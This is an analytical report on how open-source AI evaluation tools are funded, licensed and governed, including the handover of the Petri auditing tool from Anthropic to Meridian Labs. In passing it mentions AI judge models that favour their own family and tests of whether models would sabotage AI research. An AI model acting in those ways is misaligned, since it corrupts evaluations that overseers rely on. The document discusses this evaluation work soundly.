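Few open-source projects ask for donations, and those that do seldom receive enough to pay anyone. *How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) found donation links in 25,885 of nearly 78 million GitHub repositories, or about 0.03%. It also examined donations to 817 projects from npm, a collection of JavaScript packages, through two donation platforms. The median project received $55 over nine months. A few projects raised far more, which brought the mean to $6,108, but only 5% received more than $1,000 a month. For comparison, Duong wanted $15,000 a month for his work on Inspect.

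Overney and colleagues compared 337 projects in the nine months before and after their first donation. The average time to close an issue fell by about 31% when the donation arrived. But it had been rising by about 5% a month and kept rising at nearly that rate, so the improvement would have disappeared within seven to nine months. Only 16 of the projects received more than $1,000 over the nine months, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a salary.

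Of 540 GitHub projects that received donations through the platform OpenCollective, 64% spent less than a quarter of what they received. Overney and colleagues suggest that some projects were saving for a larger expense and that some developers felt uncomfortable taking money personally. Projects that spent money put about 72% of it into engineering, including payments to developers.

Donors may also get quicker help than other users. *Are Donation Badges Appealing?* (Nakasai, Hata and Matsumoto, 2018) examines how promptly the developers of Eclipse, a programming tool, responded to bug reports that carried a donor's badge. Overney and colleagues cite this research as evidence that donors can receive preferential treatment. Such a small favour matters more in an evaluation tool, where the donor could be a company with a model to test and the user left waiting could be a researcher who has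 found a fault in the scoring.

### Why growth after a grant can mislead

Overney and colleagues found that, after allowing for the amount received, commits (the individual changes that developers save to a project's code) rose by about 16% a month before the first donation and fell by about 10% a month afterwards. Donations may not have caused the decline. New releases often prompt people to donate, so the first donation may arrive when a project is unusually busy, and activity would then fall back whether or not anyone had given money.

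Grants can create the opposite illusion, because funders tend to choose projects that are already doing well. Suppose an evaluation tool has 20 contributors a month before a grant and 30 a month afterwards. The funder might claim credit for all ten extra people. But if similar tools without grants also grew, from 20 contributors to 28, most of the increase probably came from growing interest in AI. The estimate becomes

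effect = (30 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 2.

Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. Comparing their growth over several earlier months is a useful check, but it can't rule out that the funder knew one project was about to release something popular.

Public funders face the same difficulty. Outsourcing Today's *The impact of public funding on open source software development* notes that there is still no consensus on how to measure what their money achieves. Counts of contributors or commits are easy to produce, so it is tempting to report them without a comparison.

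### What changed under GitHub Sponsors

In May 2019, GitHub launched GitHub Sponsors, a way to pay individual developers, which gave researchers a much larger set of payments to study. GitHub (2019) promised to match up to $5,000 of a developer's sponsorship in the first year to encourage people to use it. Developers could sign up without a sponsor, so researchers could separate the effect of hoping to be paid from the effect of being paid.

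*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared developers who signed up for the programme with a random sample of active developers who did not. The comparison gave more weight to people in each group who resembled those in the other. After the programme's launch, developers who signed up created 54% more new repositories than the comparison group, made more commits and opened more issues.

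This estimate probably overstates the programme's effect. Conti and colleagues knew who had signed up by June 2022 but not when, so they treated all of them as affected from May 2019. If a developer became busier in 2020 and signed up in 2021 as a result, this method would count the earlier increase as an effect of the programme. The problem remains even though the two groups had been growing at the same rate before the launch.

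After receiving their first sponsorship, however, developers created 16% fewer new repositories than those who had signed up but never found a sponsor. They did slightly better in the first month and worse after that. They also opened fewer issues, but their number of commits did not change significantly. Conti and colleagues concluded that the money had crowded out some of the developers' own motivation to build things for the community.

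The amount of money seemed to make little difference. When GitHub stopped matching donations after a developer's first year, the developer's sponsorship income could fall by half, yet Conti and colleagues detected no further change in activity. They took this as evidence against the idea that developers had become discouraged because the payments were too small. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it gives the number of developers who signed up as 14,892 in one place and about 10,000 in another.

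Another explanation is that sponsored developers spent more time on projects their sponsors already used. Many developers offered sponsors something in return, such as priority support or an hour of advice. A developer who keeps writing code but starts fewer projects may be maintaining existing ones.

In their working paper *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, Medappa, Tunc and Li found a pattern that fits this explanation. They also compare changes over time between groups of developers, and they separate creating code from maintaining it. Sponsorship increased maintenance work, such as reviewing pull requests, while the number of pull requests that sponsored developers wrote stayed about the same. But sponsorship reduced creative work among contributors who were more involved in the open-source community.

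Tools like Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness lack maintenance, so they would benefit from more reviewing even if it meant fewer new projects. Medappa and colleagues' findings only partly support the claim that paid review helps volunteers. The study followed individual developers, so it doesn't show whether the extra reviews brought more newcomers to the projects.

They also found that sponsored developers asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers, though they edited and reviewed other people's posts as much as before. The funding therefore led developers to maintain the code more but share less of their knowledge with strangers, a decline that funders would miss if they looked only at the repository.

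An earlier study of 8,028 maintainers and 22,515 sponsorships, *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), found only a small, short-lived increase in activity. Sponsors mostly wanted to thank the developers of software they used, but a developer's social standing most influenced how many sponsors they attracted. Someone doing essential repairs on a little-known testing tool is therefore unlikely to earn much from sponsorships.

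It is hard to tell from activity records why people change what they do. *Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers* (Roberts, Hann and Slaughter, 2006) combined a survey with mailing lists and source code to study paid and unpaid work on the Apache projects. Conti (2024) registered a survey to follow up the GitHub Sponsors research. Without such evidence, "crowding out" and a deliberate switch to maintenance are both reasonable interpretations of the fall in new repositories.

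### When only outsiders get paid

A programme that rewards outsiders can also change how maintainers work, even if it pays the maintainers nothing. In November 2013 the Internet Bug Bounty, set up by Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne, began offering $500 to $5,000 to people who found unknown security flaws in Python. Python's maintainers judged the reports, so they did not claim rewards themselves.

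Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, compared 92 Python maintainers with 272 maintainers of Java, another major language, which the programme did not cover. They counted both bug reports and enhancement reports, which propose new features or improvements. The averages, from January 2012 to December 2019, were:

| Monthly reports per maintainer | Before the rewards | After the rewards | Change |
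|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, Python | 0.504 | 0.360 | −29% |
| Bug reports, Java | 1.515 | 1.454 | −4% |
| Enhancement reports, Python | 0.415 | 0.320 | −23% |
| Enhancement reports, Java | 0.428 | 0.510 | +19% |

The comparison with Java matters most for enhancement reports. Python's fell by 23%, but they were 35% lower than if they had followed Java's trend, in which case each maintainer would have submitted about 0.495 per month. For bug reports, the same comparison reduces the fall slightly, from 29% to 26%.

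In their main analysis, Zhou and colleagues compared 75 pairs of maintainers matched for similar earlier activity and also found that both kinds of report fell. The result held when they replaced the Java group with maintainers of Python add-on libraries. Report quality, judged by measures such as length and the share that proved valid, changed little.

Maintainers reported fewer bugs because outsiders were now finding many of them first. Their enhancement reports also fell, which is more surprising because nobody was paying outsiders for those. Zhou and colleagues think maintainers had been learning where Python needed improvement while they hunted for bugs, so they had fewer ideas when they hunted less.

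The rewards still made Python safer overall, as remaining bugs became harder to find. But total enhancement reports fell, including those from outsiders. A funder that paid strangers to find wrong answers in a benchmark could have the same problem if the benchmark's maintainers stopped reading the questions closely. Paying the maintainers to work through the reports with the people who submitted them might help, though the Python programme didn't test that.

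### One company or many

Companies usually support open source with staff, on a scale that donations can't match. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Companies’ Participation in OSS Development*, studied OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud-computing services. They excluded commits by automated accounts and identified each developer's employer at the time of each remaining commit. In the median release, companies supplied about 90% of the commits and 80% of the developers. About a tenth of the companies did 80% of the companies' work.

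Volunteers still contributed to OpenStack, and there were more of them in projects with a wider mix of companies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues sorted companies into eight types by what they wanted from OpenStack, such as selling a complete cloud service or using the software themselves. They measured the mix with entropy, which is zero when all the companies are the same type and highest when they are spread evenly across all eight.

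This is a correlation, and the companies may not have brought the volunteers in, since a useful, active project attracts both. The finding does fit earlier research, cited in the same paper, which found that fewer volunteers may join when one company has full control and contributes very heavily. Volunteers have less reason to help if they expect that company to decide everything.

Domination by one company is common even in a large shared project. *Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) also studied OpenStack. According to its abstract, which gvwilson quoted on Mastodon, more than 73% of the repositories were each dominated by a single company, and dominated projects were less likely to survive. But one of the five patterns the paper identified was "last remaining", in which a company presumably dominates because everyone else has left. In those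 cases, domination would result from the project's decline rather than cause it.

Relying on one company for most of the work on a tool is risky because the company may leave. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* that companies often withdraw their employees. If one company does 90% of the work and leaves, everyone else has to do ten times as much to keep up, whereas if ten companies do 9% each and one leaves, the others have to do about 10% more.

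The machine-learning library scikit-learn receives both public and company funding. It began as a student project in 2007 and went dormant until the French research institute Inria backed its relaunch. According to *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024), Inria has funded the library since 2010, including by paying salaries. Since 2018, companies have been able to join a consortium for €30,000 to €100,000 a year. In 2021, the French government also announced a €32 million grant.

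By November 2023, scikit-learn had 2,752 contributors. Steady public salaries didn't prevent a large community from forming, and they probably helped revive the project. But machine learning became much more popular over the same period, so one can't attribute all those contributors to the funding.

### How far this applies to evaluation tools

Many people who volunteer on AI evaluation tools hope to work in AI research. EleutherAI's members mostly left for paid jobs elsewhere, rather than choosing between paid and unpaid work on its projects. Paying such a person to stay may displace very little unpaid work, because most of that work was about to stop anyway.

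Career-minded volunteers may still leave if paid staff take all the interesting tasks. They need work that a future employer will recognise, such as a new benchmark or co-authorship of a paper. A funder could reduce this risk by paying staff for reviews and repairs and leaving some new evaluations to volunteers, which is roughly how the Inspect Evals cohorts worked. Developers who signed up for GitHub Sponsors also showed a large increase in activity. If part of that increase is real, it suggests that people work harder when they have a chance to be noticed.

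Evaluation tools also have far fewer users than scikit-learn or Python, and their contributors are harder to replace. Most scikit-learn users wouldn't notice if ten of its 2,752 contributors lost interest, but if the only two people who understood a test of hacking skills lost interest, nobody might be able to repair it. Relying on small donations makes even less sense for tools with so few users, because Overney and colleagues found that the most popular npm projects raised the most money.

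The contributor counts that evaluation projects publish don't show how much funding matters. Inspect gained many contributors after late 2024, while the British government and Meridian Labs were paying people to develop it. Paid maintainers may have attracted volunteers, but funding may also have made no difference, and the number of contributors may have grown because many more people needed to test AI models.

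Inspect Evals is a better subject for a study because its funding fell and then rose within a few months in late 2025. A researcher could measure how long its pull requests waited and how many first-time contributors returned, then compare those figures with the same ones for the LM Evaluation Harness. The comparison would have to allow for the volunteer cohorts, which bring in a group of newcomers at once. Even then, two projects would be too few to separate the effect of money from that of other events, such as a maintainer's holiday.

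### Why some test data stays private

Ordinary open-source projects usually publish everything, but a public benchmark loses much of its value once models have trained on the answers. If a model can solve a fraction *p* of the questions by itself and has memorised a random fraction *c* of the answers, its expected score is

*s* = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*).

A model that can solve 40% of the questions and has memorised 30% of the answers would score 58%. On a private set of equally difficult questions, it would score about 40%. A tester can use the gap to estimate the share of answers the model has memorised as (0.58 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.30. Without a private set, the tester might mistake the extra 18 points for ability.

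Some test material is also risky to publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that would help a person make one. Publishing the exact attacks used in a red-teaming test could let a developer block those prompts without fixing the weakness behind them. Questions taken from real conversations may reveal private details about the people who asked them.

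A sponsor may also have commercial reasons for keeping a test's answers secret. One way to distinguish these from the aim of protecting the test is to check who can see the answers. Withholding them from every AI developer protects the test, but sharing them with the sponsor and not its competitors, as with most of FrontierMath, also gives the sponsor an advantage.

Secrecy makes it harder to rely on volunteers. A student can show an employer a public pull request but not a confidential test question, so private work does less for their career and the evaluator usually has to pay for it, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Secrecy also limits who can find errors. A volunteer could find the faulty median calculation in the LM Evaluation Harness because the code was open, but only people with access can find a wrong answer in a private test.

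An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret can still publish the software that runs the test, the scoring rules, some sample questions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. When the evaluator later retires the questions and publishes them, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint and look for mistakes.

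At Epoch's advertised rates, paying mathematicians to replace 50 retired questions a year would cost $15,000 to $50,000, not including the cost of staff to check the new ones. A funder who wants the old questions to become public therefore needs to budget for their replacements.

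## Who controls the code, the name and the decisions

Whoever controls a set of retired test questions decides whether to publish them, and that may not be the organisation that runs the test. OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems, for example, while Epoch AI runs the benchmark. Several organisations can share control of a software project in a similar way, because at least six things can have different owners:

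- the copyright in the code, which lets its owner choose the licence for new versions
- the project's name, which a trademark can protect, and its web address
- the repository, including the right to merge changes and publish the packages that users install
- the roadmap, or plan for which features to add and which faults to fix first
- any private test data
- the bank account, which determines who gets paid

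A company usually holds all six for a tool its own staff wrote. Inspect Evals is more complicated. AISI credits the collection to itself, but in late 2025 Arcadia Impact's engineers reviewed the pull requests, and both AISI and private donors paid for their time. An open licence lets anyone use and change the code, but it doesn't give them any of the six.

### Contributor agreements and licence changes

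The copyright in code normally belongs to the programmer who wrote it, or to their employer, even after a maintainer merges it into a project. Under GitHub's standard terms, contributors keep that copyright and license their code under the same license as the rest of the project. A project with more than 240 contributors, such as Inspect, could therefore have dozens of copyright owners.

Some projects, such as EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, ask for more rights through a contributor licence agreement. Contributors typically keep their copyright but give broad rights to the project's steward, the organisation that holds its repository and name. These often include the right to release the code under a different licence. A copyright assignment goes further and transfers the copyright to the steward. Other projects only ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit the code,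 which gives the steward no extra rights.

A licence gives other people permission to use the owner's code. The owner doesn't need that permission, so a company that owns all the code in a tool can publish version 5 under an open licence and then release version 6 under one that forbids anyone else from selling it as a hosted service.

In August 2023, HashiCorp moved new versions of Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud servers, from an open licence to the Business Source License. Outsiders had written some of the code, but HashiCorp had asked contributors to sign agreements that let it relicense their work.

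How much these agreements matter depends on the original licence. Under the GPL, which garak used at first, a steward without agreements would have to get every contributor's permission to sell a closed version, or rewrite the code of those who refused. If each of 240 contributors had a 99% chance of replying and agreeing, the chance of all of them doing so would be 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%.

The MIT licence gives contributors much less protection, because it lets anyone, including the steward, use the code in a closed product. Contributors to Inspect or Promptfoo therefore can't stop a later version from being closed, even if they haven't signed an agreement.

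Contributor agreements also have ordinary uses, such as showing that a project has the right to distribute its code. Some agreements require the steward to keep contributions under an open licence. Contributors who want their work to stay open have reason to check for this requirement even when the steward is a nonprofit, because a nonprofit can sell its assets, as Apollo Research's nonprofit did.

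### Who can dismiss the people in charge

Maintainers make most of the daily decisions about a project, wherever it has its legal home. The legal home matters when people disagree about something important, such as a change of licence or the dismissal of a maintainer. Five kinds are common:

| Legal home | Who appoints the decision-makers | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsor | The sponsor, which usually lets the project's founders lead it | The sponsor |
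| Own nonprofit | Usually the existing board, which chooses new directors | The board, or a court or regulator if there is serious misconduct |
| Membership foundation | Member companies for the budget, and often the maintainers for technical matters | The same groups |
| Government body | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers and senior officials |
| Company | Shareholders, who elect the directors | Shareholders |

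A fiscal sponsor is the quickest choice for a small project, since the sponsor already has a bank account and a payroll. Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the project's income. At 10%, a project that raised £360,000 a year would pay £36,000, which could easily be less than running its own charity would cost.

The sponsor's systems can also limit whom a project employs. The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) says it is a project of a US charity, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs. In its job advertisement *Research Engineer*, CARMA explained that the sponsor could employ only people authorised to work in the United States and that others would work as contractors. Such a rule would have been awkward for Inspect Evals. Of the six people Arcadia Impact named in its 2025 funding request, three lived in Australia and at least one in Britain.

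An independent nonprofit does not depend on a sponsor, but its directors often choose their own successors. Donors can stop giving and volunteers can leave, but they usually cannot vote a director out. EleutherAI's contributors are in this position with its board, although many of them worked on its projects before the institute existed.

A membership foundation, such as the Linux Foundation, gives the companies that pay for a project a formal say in its budget. Competing companies may trust the project more when none of them owns it. Companies that can't afford a board seat have less influence, and ordinary users may have none. If the project is an evaluation tool, the members most able to pay could also be the developers whose models it tests.

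Government bodies answer to ministers, so voters have some distant influence over them. Interoperable Europe describes Inspect as a joint effort by AISI and the Incubator for AI, another British government team. AISI is part of a department, so it has no independent board that could stop a minister from ending Inspect's funding.

Company shareholders can replace the directors or sell the business, as happened with Promptfoo. A company can reserve board seats for people who protect its mission, as Apollo has done, but the other directors can outvote them.

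### How Petri moved from Anthropic to Meridian Labs

Petri began in Anthropic's Fellows programme, which supports AI safety researchers. Its developers built it on Inspect, so it could connect to models from most providers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that AISI used an early version of the tool to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the tool's public release on 6 October 2025.

For the release, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models from several developers. The company wrote 111 short instructions, called seeds, each describing a situation for the auditor model to create. One involved a financial adviser that learns it will soon receive orders to push clients into risky investments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest behaviour. Readers had reason to be cautious about this result, since Anthropic had written the test and developed one of the top two models.

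Anthropic still ran Petri when it released version 2.0 in January 2026. In May it handed development to Meridian Labs when it announced version 3.0. Anthropic compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. Mitchell (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company was giving up direct control of a tool it used to assess its own models.

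Meridian Labs resembles the Linux Foundation only in part. Member companies govern and pay for many Linux Foundation projects, so Anthropic's rivals can join those projects. Meridian Labs is a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools with its own staff. Its directors may be independent, but Anthropic didn't describe any way for other AI developers or Petri's users to choose them.

Here is what Anthropic and Meridian have made public about the six kinds of control:

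| What someone can control | Petri after the transfer |
|---|---|
| Copyright and licence | MIT licence, with no announced change in who owns the copyright |
| Name | Meridian calls the tool Inspect Petri, but neither organisation has announced who owns the name |
| Repository | Meridian's GitHub account |
| Roadmap | Meridian, in collaboration with AISI's Red Team |
| Test data | The built-in seeds and scoring rules are public |
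| Money | No announced payment or grant from Anthropic |

SourceForge hosts a copy of Petri and lists its licence. Aithos Research has made its own copy, and its GitHub page shows that the original is in Meridian's account.

Control of the roadmap has already affected users. According to Meridian Labs, most version 2.0 commands still work in version 3.0, but some internal changes are incompatible. Researchers who wrote their own Python code around the old version may have to revise it. Version 3.0 also separates the auditor from the model under test, so researchers can change one without changing the other.

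### Who is behind Meridian Labs

Allaire, the Meridian Labs founder who created Inspect, previously worked on Quarto, an open-source publishing system. In the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of its Engineering Playbook, he said he created Inspect so that governments, researchers and AI companies could work together on testing. Moving Petri to Meridian suits that aim, since Petri and Inspect share much of their code and many of their users.

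In announcing the transfer, Anthropic didn't name Meridian's other founders, directors or funders, and Meridian doesn't name them in Petri's documentation either. Anthropic also didn't publish a transfer agreement or say who would pay for Petri's upkeep. These omissions matter because Anthropic gave neutrality as the reason for the move. Meridian would have a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic if Anthropic paid most of its costs, but much less reason if foundations or governments did. Meridian could publish a list of large donations, as Epoch AI does, to show outsiders who funds it, and could add a conflict-of-interest policy like METR's.

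Meridian also works closely with AISI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, based on earlier work at Anthropic. Petri is a major part of how AISI tests whether models would sabotage AI research, so AISI's staff know from experience what needs fixing. However, their priorities may come before those of users who have no direct connection to Meridian.

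The two organisations' control of Inspect is even harder to separate. Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, and Mitchell writes that Meridian hosts it. But the documentation on the UK AI Security Institute's website places the repository in a UK government GitHub account that is still named after a department the government abolished in 2023. The September 2026 release also lists the institute as the author. Meridian Labs lists itself as the author of its add-ons, including *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), which lets Inspect run coding agents.

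Allaire can probably publish new versions of software from both organisations. His account on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers usually install packages, lists 12 projects. These include the core of Inspect and Inspect Evals, as well as Meridian's tools for analysing transcripts and drawing charts. PyPI lists a project on a person's page if they are one of its owners or maintainers, and either role allows them to upload releases.

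This arrangement works well while everyone agrees. If AISI and Meridian had a serious disagreement, AISI could presumably remove Meridian's access to the government repository, but it would lose some of the people who know the code best. Meridian would then have to continue with its own copy of the code and persuade users to switch to it. Each organisation therefore has a strong reason to compromise.

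### How independent Petri's results are now

Before the transfer, another AI developer could reasonably worry that Anthropic would reject a scenario that made Claude look bad. Anthropic can still suggest changes, but it no longer makes the final decision on them, and anyone can read Meridian's code to see which changes Meridian accepts.

Most of the test material still comes from Anthropic. The company released 111 seeds in October 2025 and added 70 in January 2026, for a total of 181. Meridian now says the collection has more than 170, so most of the current seeds probably date from before the transfer. The number of default scoring categories has changed little, from 36 at the first release to 38 now. Anthropic called the original seeds and categories examples rather than recommendations and encouraged researchers to change them, but many people will use the defaults.

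The choice of judge model also affects the results. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. To reduce this effect in its first comparison, it used a panel of five models: two of its own, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Suppose every judge gave its own family an advantage of *d* points. If *k* of the five judges came from a developer, its models would gain

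average advantage = *kd* / 5.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would each gain 0.4*d*, Google's would gain 0.2*d*, and xAI's would gain nothing because none of its models was on the panel. If a Claude model were the only judge, Anthropic's models would gain the full *d* and everyone else's nothing. The panel therefore reduces the bias but still favours the companies whose models are on it.

Meridian's instructions for new users include an example that tests an OpenAI model with one Claude model as auditor and another as judge. Users can easily choose other models, and careful researchers will probably use several. But someone who copies the example will get scores from a judge made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, even though Anthropic no longer runs the project.

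AI developers also control access to their models. Meridian warns users that a developer may block an account that sends too many harmful requests, and an audit can easily send that many. A developer could therefore stop an outsider from testing its model, or from using it as a judge, without controlling Petri. Developers could reduce this problem by giving known researchers written permission to run such tests.

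The transfer doesn't make Anthropic's tests of its own models more independent. The company still decides when to run Petri on an unreleased Claude model, which settings to use and which results to publish. If AISI or a university runs the same test on the released model, readers can compare the results. The transfer gives Anthropic's competitors more reason to accept Petri, but they should still ask who ran a particular test and who judged it.

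### What companies gain by giving software away

The best evidence on how a change of steward affects contributions comes from PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build AI models. Meta, which created PyTorch, moved it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Representatives of Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA made up the new PyTorch Foundation's first board. The existing maintainers, many of whom worked at Meta, kept control of technical decisions.

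Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle's 2024 working paper *Igniting Innovation* found that Meta contributed less after the move and other companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from chip manufacturers. Companies that mostly used PyTorch to build their own products did not increase their contributions.

Chip manufacturers had more to gain from the change. A company like AMD has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that work loses its value if the project's owner later favours another manufacturer. That became less likely when Meta gave up control. A company that only uses PyTorch gets the same software whoever owns it, so it has little new reason to help maintain it.

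The same pattern would have mixed results for Petri. Other AI developers might become more willing to help, since they have the most to lose from an unfair test. Most researchers who only run Petri would probably contribute no more than before, and Anthropic might assign fewer people to the project. If the original owner did 60% of the work and then halved its effort, everyone else would have to do 75% more to keep the total the same.

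PyTorch is also far larger than any evaluation tool, and one project can't show what usually happens. Other events after September 2022, such as the release of ChatGPT that November, could have affected contributions too. They could explain the whole pattern only if they affected chip manufacturers differently from other companies, which is possible because demand for AI chips grew quickly.

In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Cailean Osborne examined 43 donations of AI software by companies to the Linux Foundation. The companies hoped to attract outside contributors, reduce their development costs and influence industry standards. Osborne concluded that sharing control helped them achieve these aims, because outsiders were more willing to adopt and improve software that no single company governed.

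Anthropic says it transferred Petri for a similar reason, because a neutral tool is more likely to become a standard. If Petri becomes one, other developers will test their models for behaviours that Anthropic originally chose to measure. That influence would benefit Anthropic, and it might benefit everyone else too if the tests are good. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the donation is useful if Meridian has the money and staff to maintain Petri.

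### If a company stopped work on a free tool

Anyone can fork a red-teaming tool released under the MIT licence by copying its repository, as Aithos Research did with Petri. They can do this even if the company that owns the tool stops all public work on it. They get the code and its history, along with any documentation, automated tests and attacks stored there, and only have to keep the licence notice.

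The new maintainers would need a different name if the company objected to their use of the old one, because the MIT licence doesn't grant trademark rights. They would also need a new package name. Anyone who used the old installation command would keep getting the company's last version, perhaps for years, without learning that the fork existed. The maintainers would have to publicise the fork through documentation, conferences and the projects that depend on the tool.

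Hosted services are harder to replace. If the company's computers generated the attacks and graded the answers, the copied program might install correctly but fail when it tried to connect to them. The fork's maintainers would have to write their own service or let users connect a model of their choice. Even if every attack still worked, a new grading model could change the scores. The maintainers should run the old and new graders on the same saved answers, if possible before the company turns off its service, so users can tell how much of any change comes from the grader.

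The fork would also need engineers who understand the code well enough to review and test contributions. Some of the company's former staff might help, but others would have new jobs or contracts that prevented them. Contributors would quickly notice if nobody did this work. Duong told Arcadia Impact that the maintainers of Inspect Evals had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three working days and tested his changes themselves.

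At Arcadia Impact's rate, three full-time staff would cost £360,000 a year, or £400,000 if computing added £40,000. Forty organisations could share that for £10,000 each, but if only ten agreed to pay, each would owe £40,000. The fork would then have the same free-rider problem as the original tool, with smaller reserves and less time to solve it.

A smaller team could start by fixing security faults and keeping the tool compatible with new models. One engineer might manage this for a while, for about £120,000 a year. Adding new attacks would have to wait, so the tool would gradually become less useful for testing newer models. Users might accept that if the alternative was to rebuild all their tests in garak or PyRIT.

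Forks succeed more often when some companies depend heavily on the software. After HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence, businesses that sold services based on it supported a fork called OpenTofu, which soon joined the Linux Foundation. These businesses needed to keep serving their customers and could pay engineers to work on the fork. Few businesses depend that heavily on an evaluation tool, though a security company that has built its product on one might.

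Users also have to agree on which fork to support. If two groups each started a fork, they would divide the available engineers and money, and the forks' scores might soon stop being comparable. A steward that expects to stop work can prevent much of this by announcing the date several months ahead, publishing the code for its hosted services and transferring the project's name to one group of maintainers. It could also give them the old package name, so existing users would receive the fork's next version as an ordinary update.
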